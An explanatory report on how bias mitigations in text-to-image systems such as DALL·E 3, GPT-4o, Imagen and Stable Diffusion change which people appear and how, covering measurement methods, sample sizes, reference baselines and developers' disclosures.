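# How bias mitigations change the portrayal of social groups in text-to-image systems, and why developers' mitigations differ

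## Where developers can change how people are portrayed

Text-to-image systems produce pictures from written requests. Examples include the image tool in OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Imagen, and Stable Diffusion, whose trained network anyone can download. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) reports that requests that mention no gender or race often produce pictures of mostly one group, and that pictures of particular cultures often become caricatures.

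Developers try to limit bias by filtering the training images, adjusting the trained network, rewriting users' requests and blocking some results. A developer's mitigation stack is the full set of such measures it applies between collecting data and delivering an image. Each measure can change portrayal, meaning who appears in the images and how the images show them, and some change it in ways the developer did not intend.

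The prompt "a photo of a doctor" is a useful example to follow through the whole process. It is underspecified because it names an occupation but leaves gender, race, age and almost everything else open. The kind of doctor a system most often shows in response is its default depiction of a doctor.

### From captions to a picture

A text-to-image model learns from images paired with captions. For Stable Diffusion the pairs came from LAION-5B, a public collection scraped from the web. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, and its training works by spoiling pictures. Software mixes a training image x₀ with random noise ε in rising amounts, so that the spoiled image at step t is

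xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε,

where ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t rises. By the last step almost nothing but noise is left. A neural network receives the spoiled image together with its caption and learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise, estimates the noise with the network, removes a little of it and repeats, with the prompt steering every estimate.

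This network works with two other parts. A text encoder, usually trained earlier on other web data, turns the prompt into numbers, and a compression model lets the network work on a compact version of the image instead of on pixels. Smith and colleagues count both as sources of skew. If the encoder places "doctor" close to "man", the encoded prompt already favors images of men before the network starts removing noise. Compression tuned to common faces may discard details of skin tone or facial structure that were rare in the training data, and no later step can restore them.

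Some newer systems generate images differently. The image generator OpenAI added to GPT-4o in 2025 is autoregressive, meaning it builds an image in sequence, with each piece depending on the pieces before it, much as a language model builds a sentence. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the generator is embedded in the chat model.

The trained network approximates a conditional probability, which is how likely each possible image is given the words in the prompt. The words "a doctor" can leave gender open, but a photograph of a doctor's face nearly always shows something that a viewer will read as gender, along with a skin tone, a rough age, some clothes and a room. The network has no separate rule for details the prompt leaves out. It fills them in based on the training images that had similar captions, and chance determines which of the likely doctors appears.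 Because a second run gives another doctor, the default portrayal of a doctor is a pattern across many images, and any one image is weak evidence of it.

### Why the default can be more skewed than the data

Text-to-image models can show fewer women in an occupation than their training data do, partly because of how people write captions. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of 62 occupations with training images whose captions named the same occupations. For engineers, women made up 25% of the training images and 10% of the generated ones. Caption writers tend to indicate gender when it is unexpected. Among training images of mechanics, 68% of those showing women had captions that indicated gender, compared with 30% of those showing men. A prompt that asks only for an engineer resembles the captions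 that don't indicate gender. Women made up 10% of the engineer images with such captions, the same share as in the generated images.

Wording explains much of the gap, but roughly a third of the average gap across occupations remained when Seshadri and colleagues compared the prompts only with captions that resembled them and contained no gender words. A data set could include a fair number of women who are doctors, and images generated from the prompt "doctor" could still fail to reflect most of them, because their captions read "female doctor".

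Guidance, a setting that diffusion systems commonly use, adds a further push. At each step the network makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler, the procedure that turns noise into an image, exaggerates the difference. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, write the guided estimate as

s(x; y) + w · [s(x; y) − s(x; ∅)],

where s is the direction in which the noisy image x should move next, y is the prompt, ∅ is an empty prompt and w is the guidance strength. A larger w gives pictures that match the prompt more closely and usually look better, at a cost in variety. It also pulls them towards the most typical doctor in the data. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) offers an account of when the variety goes: early in the process guidance suppresses the less common kinds of picture, and late in the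 process it shrinks the differences within the kinds that are left.

Roos and colleagues point out that a model can look skewed compared with employment statistics even if it only reproduces the proportions in its training data. That comparison therefore can't establish whether the data were balanced. Skew that comes from the data might be fixed with better data, while skew the model adds might require different training or sampling.

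### What can change in a portrayal

A mitigation can change who appears. For example, it can change the mix of apparent genders, skin tones, ages and visible disabilities across many pictures of a doctor. This is the easiest change to count.

A mitigation can also change how an image frames the person in it, through setting, clothing, pose, role, sexualisation and affective framing (the positive, neutral or negative mood the image gives the person). Counting faces does not measure these differences. For example, two sets of images may contain equal numbers of women doctors, but the women may study scans in one set and smile beside a male surgeon in the other.

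Accuracy is a separate matter. A picture can contradict the request, the historical facts or ordinary anatomy. The prompt "a photo of a doctor" specifies little, so showing a varied set of doctors is not an error. But a request for America's founding fathers determines who should appear. A system that varies their race is over-correcting, which means diversifying where the request or the facts leave no room for it. OpenAI tested its GPT-4o image generator on the founding fathers prompt.

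The system may also refuse to produce an image. If a filter blocks requests that name a religion, disability or sexuality more often than requests that don't, people in those groups will appear less often in the output, and the refusals will leave no skewed image as evidence.

Smith and colleagues sort the research into six types of bias that cover nearly the same problems: representation, stereotyping, composition (people landing in the wrong roles in a scene with several elements), fidelity, censorship and amplification. Amplification is a difference between the output and the training data, so it can't be seen in any single picture.

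### The points of intervention

The first thing developers can change is the training data. Data filtering removes images before training, usually with a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories such as "violent" and "acceptable". Reweighting keeps the images but makes some count for more, so that the data match a distribution the developer has chosen. Both methods can change who appears in generated images and how they are portrayed, because they change the examples the model learns from.

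Filters aimed at sexual content can also remove a disproportionate number of images of women, because web collections contain many sexualised images of women and a classifier may learn the association. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) links its looser broad filters to a reduction in that bias. Changing the training data cannot guarantee the result for a particular prompt. Reweighting is also limited to the images already collected, so if the data contain a dozen photographs of doctors in wheelchairs, it can only give those dozen more weight. Revising these choices later means retraining the model, and Smith and colleagues note that full retraining often requires a prohibitive amount of computing.

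Post-training adjusts a trained network's weights, the numbers it learned in the first round of training. A developer can continue training on a smaller, chosen set of images, or edit the weights that link a concept such as "doctor" to its usual appearance. A developer can also train the network to produce images that score higher on a reward model, a second network that rates images for quality or fit to the prompt. In its GPT-4o addendum, OpenAI names more diverse post-training examples as a way to make output more balanced.

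Post-training can change both the mix of doctors a system shows and how they look, even when the developer only wanted better pictures. Many of the reward models used to tune for quality learn from people's choices between images. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, report that reward scores vary with race and gender presentation even when images otherwise match, and *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) describes a tendency to favour attractive faces. Post-training changes a system's tendencies but does not guarantee what any one picture will show.

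Developers can change the sampling without changing the model's weights. Roos and colleagues increased or reduced the skew in the same trained model's pictures by altering settings such as the guidance strength and the number of steps. Developers can also steer the sampling deliberately. *Debias Anything* (2026) proposes an adapter that connects an unchanged diffusion model to a network trained on images and text together, and uses the connection to push pictures towards fairness and variety as they form. OpenAI used steering in DALL·E 3 against sexualised images. When a classifier flagged a picture, the system ran the prompt again and steered the sampling away from whatever had set off the flag. Sampling can only change how often the network draws what it is already able to draw, so a kind of doctor that it draws badly will still come out badly.

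The remaining measures act on the text going in or the picture coming out, without changing the image model. Many services use a language model to rewrite the user's request before it reaches the image model. The language model follows a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. "A photo of a doctor" might reach the image model as a photo of a woman in her fifties with dark brown skin and grey hair, reading a chart beside a hospital window. Prompt rewriting can immediately and quite precisely change who appears in the picture, with no retraining.

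The words a rewriter adds can also change parts of the image they don't describe. In one of OpenAI's DALL·E 3 examples, adding "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading in a park changed the blurred scenery behind him as well as the man. The rewriter also has to separate open prompts from closed ones. If it overlooks an open prompt, the default returns, and if it treats a closed prompt as open, it over-corrects. Newer systems can do much more than reword at this stage. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that reasons and searches the web to turn a basic prompt into a finished image. Rewriting doesn't change the image model's associations, so any trait the new wording omits still gets the old default.

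Input checks determine whether a request goes ahead. A check may be a list of forbidden words, a classifier or a chat model that declines requests. It can change how often the system refuses and for which subjects, but not how an approved picture looks.

Output checks examine the finished image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that screens requests before they reach the image generator and a monitoring model that examines the inputs and the final image. An output check can only block an image or trigger another attempt, but it can still affect who appears. If a classifier wrongly flags images of women doctors more often than images of men doctors, users see fewer of the women the model generated. Some systems also generate several candidates and deliver the one with the highest reward score, so the reward model's preferences influence the result again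 at this stage.

### One model, several systems

The model is the trained network, and the system is the product built around it, including the prompt rewriter, classifiers and rules. A report about how a doctor looked in a DALL·E 3 image usually describes the system's output, and the same model may produce a different-looking doctor in another system.

An app and an API, the interface through which other software calls a service, can apply different mitigations. OpenAI noted in 2023 that ChatGPT and the DALL·E 3 API had different system-level mitigations in some cases and could give different results. As of December 2026, according to OpenAI's *Image generation* guide, programmers can call an image model directly through the Image API or use the Responses API, where a chat model receives the request first. According to OpenAI's *Image generation* page for that tool, the chat model automatically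 revises the prompt and returns the new wording in a field called "revised_prompt". The same request for a picture of a doctor can therefore reach the same image model in two different wordings.

Neither route gives access to the model alone. OpenAI filters all prompts and generated images, although programmers can choose a less restrictive setting, and the error for a blocked request may show whether it was blocked at the input or output stage. According to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, rewriting is on by default for several versions of Imagen 3 and 4, but programmers can turn it off. The API returns the rewritten prompt only when the original had fewer than 30 words, so programmers cannot see what changed in longer prompts. OpenAI also lets personalisation settings influence the defaults, so two people who ask the same app for a doctor on the same day may get different portrayals.

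The developer of an open-weight model, such as Stable Diffusion, publishes the weights, and anyone can run them on their own hardware. The weights retain the effects of filtering, reweighting and post-training, but whoever runs the model sets the guidance strength and decides whether to add the rewriter and the checks. Smith and colleagues warn that bias may persist under a prompt-based fix and become visible when someone uses the model without the guardrails. Users can also retrain the weights to strengthen a mitigation or undo it.

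A hosted service keeps the weights on the developer's machines, and outsiders can use only what the system exposes. The developer can apply a rewriter or filter to every user and replace it overnight, so a product's images of doctors may show a different mix of people in April than in March even though the model hasn't changed. The two arrangements overlap because companies also host open-weight models behind their own rewriters and filters.

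## How to isolate and measure a mitigation's effect

To isolate one mitigation's effect, evaluators need a way to measure portrayal, enough images to rule out chance, and a comparison in which little else differs. They also need to decide what the images should have looked like.

### Counting who appears

The simplest measure is a category share. If nₖ of the N images show a person in category k, the share is

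pₖ = nₖ / N.

Shares are easy to understand, but pooling them across prompts can make a stereotyped system look balanced. A system that shows only men for "engineer" and only women for "nurse" has a pooled share of 50% women. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, avoid this by taking the gap between men and women for each prompt, ignoring its direction, and averaging over the set of prompts P:

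bias score = (1/|P|) · Σ |n_men − n_women| / (n_men + n_women).

The engineer-and-nurse system scores 1, the worst possible result.

Pooled scores can also hide a lack of racial variety within individual batches of images. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, trained an image model to vary the people it shows. Their pooled balance score for five racial categories, where 1 means equal shares, rose from 0.49 to 0.77. But only 19% of the 16-image batches contained all five categories, up from 9%. A generator that chose among the categories at random, with equal probability for every prompt, would reach 86%.

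Normalised entropy condenses the shares into one number:

H = −(1 / log K) · Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where K is the number of categories and an empty category adds nothing. The result is 0 when every image shows one category and 1 when all categories are equally common. It has no direction, so 80% women and 80% men both give 0.72. It also changes little near balance: a fall from 50% to 40% women lowers it only from 1 to 0.97. Small samples tend to push it down because they miss rare categories.

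The heterogeneous-output rate is the share of prompts that yield more than one value of a trait across m repeated generations. OpenAI uses 20 generations per prompt for its published scores. For a single prompt, the chance of getting more than one value is

1 − Σ pₖᵐ.

Suppose a system shows women in 5% of its images for every prompt. The chance that at least one of 20 images shows a woman is 1 − 0.95²⁰, so the system would have a heterogeneous-output rate of about 64% despite a strong skew.

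| Women's share for every prompt | Normalised entropy | Expected heterogeneous-output rate, 20 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 18% |
| 5% | 0.29 | 64% |
| 20% | 0.72 | 99% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 100% |

The rate is useful for spotting a system that almost never shows a group, but it barely separates 20% from 50%. It also depends on the number of images per prompt. The system with 5% women would score 23% with five images and 99% with a hundred, so two published rates are comparable only if they are based on the same number of images per prompt.

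Missing images can distort all of these measures. The chat model sometimes failed to call DALL·E 3, so OpenAI rescaled the shares to add up to 100%. Rescaling is reasonable if the images are missing at random. If a filter blocks one group more often, the researcher also needs to report how many requests for each group produced no image.

### Reading gender and race from a face

Before anyone can calculate a share, someone has to assign each image to a category. With thousands of images, researchers usually leave this to a classifier, and its errors carry over into every measure above. Lyu and colleagues had two people label 6,000 images from three open-weight models and checked seven automatic detectors against the labels. FairFace, a widely used face classifier, was right about 98.7% of the men and 88.3% of the women. At those rates, a set of images that is exactly half women would appear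 to contain

0.5 × 0.883 + 0.5 × 0.013 = 0.448,

or about 45% women. A true rise of 10 percentage points would look like a rise of 8.7 points. Before-and-after comparisons therefore suffer less from this error than single measurements do, provided the mitigation leaves the classifier's error rates alone. It might not. A rewriter that adds older people, headscarves or dim lighting may also produce faces that are harder to classify.

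Discarding images can distort a bias measurement more than mislabelling them. In the images that Lyu and colleagues collected, about one in eight had no person, several people or no clear face. One detector, CLIP-Prob, uses CLIP, a network that represents images and text as comparable lists of numbers, and keeps only images it can label with high confidence. It labelled 98.2% of those correctly but discarded about 81% of the usable images and overstated one model's bias by 27%. As a result, the least biased of the three models ranked as the second most biased.

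A classifier's accuracy also depends on the test images. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) reports that FairFace identified gender correctly in every image in a curated set and race in 93% of them. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) checks classifiers on 1,832 faces generated from prompts that specified the group, such as "a group of three Black women". Each face therefore has a known label, but a model given an explicit label may draw an unusually typical face, and faces from open prompts may be harder to classify.

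Onoda and colleagues compared three automatic labellers on faces from occupation prompts. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Agreement on race between pairs of labellers was only 0.37 to 0.45 on the original model's images, compared with 0.86 between the two people who labelled gender for Lyu and colleagues. Agreement was lowest for faces that FairFace labelled Indian or Latino, where all three labellers agreed on only 14–26% of images. In a separate test on labelled photographs, the CLIP-based labeller labelled 212 of 500 White faces as Latino. An apparent rise in Latino doctors measured with that labeller could therefore be mostly labelling error.

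Classifier error does not explain every skew. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) points out that FairFace would have to misclassify a large proportion of non-White faces as White for error to account for the White majority in the paper's images. A mediocre classifier can still be accurate enough to detect a large gap, but its errors may account for a gap of a few points between similar groups.

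Labeling gender or ethnicity in generated images also raises an ethical problem. The people shown do not exist and have no identity to report, so a label can only estimate how a viewer might read the face. Nizam and Davis (2026) argue in *Who Defines Fairness?* that race depends on social context and that appearance alone does not reliably reveal it. They instead measure skin tone, using an angle calculated from the colors of the facial pixels. This avoids a claim about identity, but lighting and artistic style can change the result.

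The categories also exclude some people. All seven detectors that Lyu and colleagues tested offer only male and female, so non-binary people cannot appear in the results. Onoda and colleagues had no category for Middle Eastern, Indigenous or multiracial people. When FairFace assigned some probability to "Middle Eastern", they dropped that probability and rescaled the rest. A developer who tunes a system to such a measure does not improve its score by showing the people the measure leaves out. The same classifiers also work on photographs of real people, who may not have agreed to let software sort them by race.

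Human labellers can be allowed to answer "uncertain" instead of guessing, as they were in *EquiSteer* (2026), where two people labelled 600 images without knowing which came from the modified model. Human labelling is slower than automated labelling, so the study used their labels to check a language model that then labelled the remaining images.

### Measuring how people are shown

Face counts miss setting, role and mood. One broader measure is image-embedding similarity. CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers, v, called an embedding, and the similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

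sim(i, j) = (vᵢ · vⱼ) / (‖vᵢ‖ ‖vⱼ‖).

A high average similarity over all pairs of images from one prompt means the pictures look alike. Researchers can also compare sets of images, for example to see whether pictures of "a person" look more like pictures of one group than another. However, the score reflects everything in the frame, not just the people. Pictures of ten different doctors in the same consulting room may score as more alike than pictures of one doctor in ten places. A rewriter that adds varied rooms and lighting could therefore lower the average without changing who appears. CLIP also learned from captioned web images, so its own associations affect which pictures it places close together.

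Automatic sentiment scoring attempts to measure affective framing. In one common method, a captioning model describes each image and a second program rates the description from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). The difference between two sets of images is

D = mean score of set A − mean score of set B.

If the caption omits a facial expression, the score doesn't reflect it. The program may also treat words such as "blind" or "wheelchair" as negative, and so give a low score to a cheerful picture of a blind woman. It could also give a very high score to a patronising picture of a disabled person as an inspiration to others.

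A classifier's accuracy needs to be checked separately for each group. The attractiveness classifier in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* misclassified 23% of female faces and 9% of male faces. If a mitigation changed the ratio of women to men, the average score could change just because the classifier's errors differ between the two groups.

In human pairwise judgment, people compare two images and choose the one that better meets a criterion, such as showing the person respectfully. If images from the mitigated system win w of n comparisons, excluding ties, the preference rate is w/n, and 0.5 means no overall preference. People can notice a demeaning role or a badly drawn prosthesis that no automatic score covers. But the result is relative, so the winning image may still be demeaning. It also depends on who judges, because members of the group shown may object to details that others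 overlook. Judges should not know which system made which image, and the images should appear in random order.

### How many images a comparison needs

Suppose one version of a system shows 40% women and another shows 50%. The number of independent images needed from each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385.

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a difference of this size. Telling 50% from 45% takes about four times as many images.

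Images from the same prompt are not independent, because if the first five pictures of a plumber show men, the sixth probably will too. With m images per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 20 images per prompt and a correlation of 0.1 between images from the same prompt, each version needs about 1,120 images. With a correlation of 0.4, it needs about 3,300. The higher correlation is plausible for gender, because in almost a third of the prompt-and-model combinations that Lyu and colleagues tested, every usable image showed a man. Adding prompts is therefore usually better than generating more images for the same ones.

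Researchers can recover some of the lost precision by giving both versions the same prompts and comparing the results prompt by prompt. OpenAI compared the safety outcomes of ChatGPT Images 2.5 and the previous version this way. It used McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts on which the two versions' outcomes differed. Onoda and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by resampling whole prompts, which accounts for the similarity among results from the same prompt.

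Results from even a very large sample apply only to the kinds of prompt in it. In tests by Onoda and colleagues, the open-weight model FLUX.1-dev generated 91% women for prompts about "a person" but 65% men for prompts about occupations. Small changes in wording can also affect results. An unmodified Stable Diffusion model had a racial balance score of 0.33 for "a professional headshot" of someone in an occupation and 0.56 for "a candid photo" of them at work. A researcher who changed the wording between two tests could easily mistake the resulting difference for the effect of a mitigation.

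### Separating the mitigation from the model

The best design compares the same model with and without one mitigation, keeping everything else fixed. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) keeps the prompt fixed and reuses the same random starting noise at every guidance strength, so any change in the images must come from the guidance strength.

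*Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) reports more demographic skew in image systems that include a language model than in systems that don't. This comparison is weak because the systems also differ in many other ways. The paper then compares the internal text of one model with and without its default system prompt, which gives much better evidence of the system prompt's effect.

Testing a data filter this way requires training two models, and training results vary by chance. When Onoda and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev three times with the same method, the racial balance score averaged 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.08. If each model is trained only once, a useless filter could look helpful by chance. The measured effect also depends on which other mitigations are active. A rewriter may seem more effective in a test without output checks if those checks would have blocked images of some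 of the people it added.

Outsiders often cannot switch a mitigation off, so the next best design is a prompt swap. The researcher captures the rewritten prompts that a product returns, then runs both the originals and the rewrites through another model. This table gives invented figures for the share of images showing women.

| | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 45% |
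| Model B | 30% | 50% |

Suppose the product built on model A rewrites prompts and the product built on model B does not. On the original prompts, model A shows 20% women and model B shows 30%. Rewriting adds 25 points to model A's share, so users see 45% women in its product and 30% in the other. They might conclude that model A is less biased, even though it shows 10 points fewer women than model B when both receive the original prompts.

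The bottom row gives another way to split the same gap. In model B the rewritten prompts add 20 points, and on those prompts model A shows 5 points fewer women, so −5 + 20 = 15. The two splits differ because the same words have different effects in different models. If model A's developer doesn't let anyone skip the rewriter, the researcher can't measure the 20% figure and has to estimate the rewriter's effect in model A from model B, which gives 20 points instead of the true 25.

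Swapping rewritten prompts between systems also transfers every other detail the rewriter added, such as clothes, rooms and lighting. A third set of prompts, with these details but without the words for gender or race, would show how much of the change the gender and race words caused. The swap cannot measure the effects of data filters, post-training or output checks, because only the text moves between systems.

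Comparisons of whole products provide the weakest evidence about a mitigation's effect, though they provide the best evidence about what users get. Two products usually differ in training data, architecture, age and house style as well as in mitigations. A newer model may draw a wheelchair properly because it draws everything better. A product that favors glossy portraits will show people differently from one that favors snapshots, whatever its developer did about bias. For example, a comparison of how Stable Diffusion XL and DALL·E 3 depict disability can't separate the effects of their mitigations from those of their other differences.

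Measuring tools can also perform differently on images from different products. Face++, a commercial face classifier that Lyu and colleagues tested, returned no predictions for images from Stable Diffusion 3. Comparing one product before and after an announced fix removes some of the differences between products, but the developer may also have updated the model in the same release.

### What to compare the result with

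A change in portrayal is an improvement only relative to some reference, such as equal shares or occupational statistics. Lyu and colleagues cite a Bloomberg analysis in which women made up about 3% of Stable Diffusion's images of judges, while 34% of US judges are women. The share in the images is about 47 points below equal shares and 31 points below the occupational statistics. A mitigation that raised it to 50% would achieve equal shares but exceed the occupational statistics by 16 points.

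Equal shares need no outside data and treat no group as the default. But the target depends on the choice of categories. Each group gets 20% with five racial categories and about 14% with seven. Smith and colleagues found that researchers rarely defend equal shares as an ideal, and they warn that a system can reach a 50/50 split and still serve one group worse. They treat equal quality across groups as a separate standard.

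Occupational statistics provide a real-world baseline for the pictures. *INFELM* (2025) measures representation bias against official figures, and Smith and colleagues cite work by Naik and Nushi in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within five points of US workforce figures. But matching this baseline would reproduce past exclusion from a profession. The baseline also varies by country, and no statistics exist for a prompt such as "a happy person".

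The local population is another option, and it covers prompts that don't name a job. The developer must then decide what counts as local and find out where the user is. OpenAI says its eventual goal is to have defaults better suited to a user's location, but also says that its data do not imply a single correct balance.

Nizam and Davis leave the choice to the user. In their method, target-based prompting, the user first picks a target, such as equal shares or the statistics for a country. For a statistical target, a language model looks up the proportions and returns them with sources and a confidence score. The system then divides the images among more specific prompts in those proportions. If the target for a group is 20% and the user wants 50 images, ten of the prompts name that group. When the language model finds no reliable figures, the system defaults to equal shares of six skin types.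 Because the target is on record, anyone can calculate how far the images are from it:

alignment error = Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²,

where qₖ is the target share and pₖ the share in the images. With three skin-tone groups and equal targets, the error runs from 0 to 0.67.

Across 30 occupations, with a target of equal representation, the method reduced the average error in one Stable Diffusion model from 0.129 to 0.030. Two earlier debiasing methods, EntiGen and ITI-GEN, raised the error to 0.378 and 0.335. Dark-skinned people appeared in 77–93% of EntiGen's images, depending on the status of the occupation, against a target of 33%. EntiGen would have looked successful in a study that only counted darker-skinned people. Nizam and Davis think it overshot the target because captions mention dark skin more often than light skin, so the model responds more strongly to words for dark skin.

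A stated target can still be a bad one, because the language model may retrieve wrong figures or a user could choose a target that excludes people. When the target comes from official statistics, the prompts name racial groups but the method measures skin tone in the results, and the two do not match one to one. Nizam and Davis therefore calculate the error only when the target is a distribution of skin tones. They did not test whether naming a group also changed people's clothes, expressions or surroundings.

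Most studies also don't say how close is close enough. Smith and colleagues distinguish studies that only name a target from those that also set a tolerance and a rule for passing or failing, and they want the second kind whenever someone claims to have achieved fairness. Rahman and colleagues provide such a rule. The auditor chooses a reference and a tolerance in advance, then estimates the largest gap from the reference across K settings with N images each. The margin of error is

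ε = √( ln(2K/α) / 2N ),

where α is the accepted risk that the true gap lies outside the margin. If the gap plus ε is within the tolerance, the model passes. If the gap minus ε is above the tolerance, it fails, and otherwise the audit is inconclusive. With five settings, 500 images per setting and a 5% risk, ε is about 7 points, so even a perfectly balanced model could not pass with a tolerance of 5 points. It would need at least 1,060 images at each setting.

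## What developers disclose about their mitigations

Evaluators need to know that a mitigation exists before they can isolate its effect. They mostly learn about mitigations from system cards and model cards, in which developers describe a product's data, safety measures and test results. Outsiders can sometimes infer a mitigation from the images a product generates, but the developer's account is usually the only evidence about what happened in training.

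### Eight developers compared

The table covers OpenAI, Google (Gemini and Imagen), Adobe (Firefly), Midjourney, xAI (Grok Imagine), Stability AI (Stable Diffusion), Black Forest Labs (FLUX) and the Chinese company ByteDance (Seedream). "Disclosed" means the developer has described the measure, whatever its purpose. "Inferred" means outsiders deduced it from the product's behavior. "Unknown" means that, as of December 2026, neither the documents nor the outside tests cited so far show that the developer uses the measure. The developer may still use it or have described it elsewhere.

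| Developer | Training data | Post-training | Sampling | Prompt rewriting | Input and output checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Disclosed, October 2023 and September 2026 | Disclosed as a plan, March 2025 | Disclosed for DALL·E 3, October 2023 | Disclosed, October 2023 and December 2026 | Disclosed, October 2023 to September 2026 |
| Google | Disclosed, November 2025 to June 2026 | Disclosed, November 2025 to June 2026 | Unknown | Disclosed for Imagen, undated | Disclosed, November 2025 to June 2026 |
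| Adobe | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Inferred, about 2023 | Unknown |
| Stability AI, Black Forest Labs | Unknown | Unknown | User's choice with downloaded weights, otherwise unknown | User's choice with downloaded weights, otherwise unknown | User's choice with downloaded weights, otherwise unknown |
| Midjourney, xAI, ByteDance | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Developers may disclose a measure with almost no detail. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) lists dataset filtering, "conditional pre-training", further training on chosen examples, reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback, written safety policies, and safety filtering in the product. Conditional pre-training usually means attaching labels to training examples so that the developer can later use them to steer the model. Google does not say which labels it used, which images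 it removed, or whether it intended any of these steps to change who appears in a picture. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) give the same list. For the training data, all three cards refer readers to the cards for the language models that Google built the image models on.

None of those lists mentions prompt rewriting, although Google Cloud's guide to Imagen documents a rewriter that is on by default. Readers therefore can't assume that Gemini handles prompts the way Imagen does.

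The evidence about Adobe comes from AlgorithmWatch's *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others*, a small test of Firefly, Midjourney and the Russian model Kandinsky on the same four prompts. The people in Firefly's pictures varied in skin tone and gender, sometimes with comical results, so AlgorithmWatch concluded that Firefly seemed to rewrite prompts automatically. That is a reasonable guess, but more varied training data or post-training could also produce this variety.

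The evidence that Firefly adapts to the user's country is stronger. For "A presidential candidate is giving a speech in the street", Firefly changed the flags and backgrounds to suit Spain and Germany. A trained network has no access to a user's location, so another part of the system must have supplied the country, perhaps by adding it to the prompt. The scenes were still inaccurate. AlgorithmWatch notes that neither country's citizens elect a president, and that Germans frowned on waving the national flag until recently.

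Midjourney's candidates were all white American men, and its doctors were white men who seemed to live in the 1950s. The developer could have had no bias mitigation, or one that did not work on these prompts. The test also used too few pictures to show how common other kinds of candidate or doctor would be in a larger sample.

Stability AI and Black Forest Labs both publish weights, so outsiders can test a model's defaults directly, but they can't determine from the weights what the developer removed from the training data. A researcher can find that a model rarely shows women engineers, but not whether a filter, the original web data or the captions caused it.

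### OpenAI's disclosures from DALL·E 2 to GPT-4o

OpenAI has published more about the people its systems show than Google has in its recent image-model cards. It adapted DALL·E 3's data filters from DALL·E 2's. It had studied the side effects of those earlier filters in an experiment (see the next section). For DALL·E 3, it loosened the broad filters and added narrower ones for graphic sexualisation and hateful images.

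Before the launch in October 2023, OpenAI gave an early version to a small number of users. The people in the resulting pictures were mostly white, young and female. In response, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions so that its rewritten prompts would describe a wider range of people. It also tried adding a second language model to revise the prompts again, but launched with the new instructions alone to keep the system fast and simple.

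OpenAI is unusually open in the DALL·E 3 card about problems that remained. It reports a Western point of view, a preference for conventionally beautiful people, and a risk that rewriting a request would change its meaning. It also concedes that its more diverse default might not match the population of any particular region.

DALL·E 3 also sometimes produced suggestive pictures from innocent requests, such as one for a person enjoying a picnic, most noticeably in pictures of women. OpenAI trained a classifier to catch sexual images. On one benchmark, the final version detected 88.1% of them and wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless images, down from 22.3% for the first version. The published table doesn't separate pictures of women from pictures of men, so readers can't tell whether most of the wrongly flagged images were of women.

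In March 2025 OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT with the image generator in GPT-4o. In the system card addendum, OpenAI lists its safety measures as refusals by the chat model, blocking of prompts and finished images, and extra protections for minors. The list does not include rewriting prompts to diversify people. OpenAI had tried to block every picture of a public figure in the DALL·E series, but with GPT-4o it let adult public figures opt out instead.

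In the addendum, OpenAI reports rerunning conversations in which testers had tried to get around its rules, using different safeguards. With only prompt and output blocking, the system avoided harmful output in 95.5% of cases and wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. Adding the chat model's refusals raised these rates to 97.1% and 14.4%. On prompts that resembled everyday use, wrongful refusals were much rarer, at 0.4% without the chat model's refusals and 0.7% with them. OpenAI does not break these rates down by the group a user asked to see, so they do not show whether requests for some groups failed more often.

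As a safeguard, OpenAI blocked GPT-4o from editing realistic photographs of children at launch. It built a classifier to recognise children and tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. In a test set, the classifier correctly identified 97% of the realistic children but only 78% of the realistic adults. OpenAI warns that it may mistake younger-looking adults for children, so the system could refuse to edit these adults' own photographs.

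### The March 2025 demographic results

The addendum also compares the people in GPT-4o's pictures with those in DALL·E 3's. OpenAI used open prompts for one person, such as "a happy person" and "a doctor", and for groups, such as three construction workers. It measured the mix of people using entropy, which it calls "skew", although a higher value means a more even mix.

| Result | DALL·E 3, single people | GPT-4o, single people | DALL·E 3, groups | GPT-4o, groups |
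|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 86% | 79% | 61% | 56% |
| Female | 14% | 21% | 35% | 44% |
| Gender entropy | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
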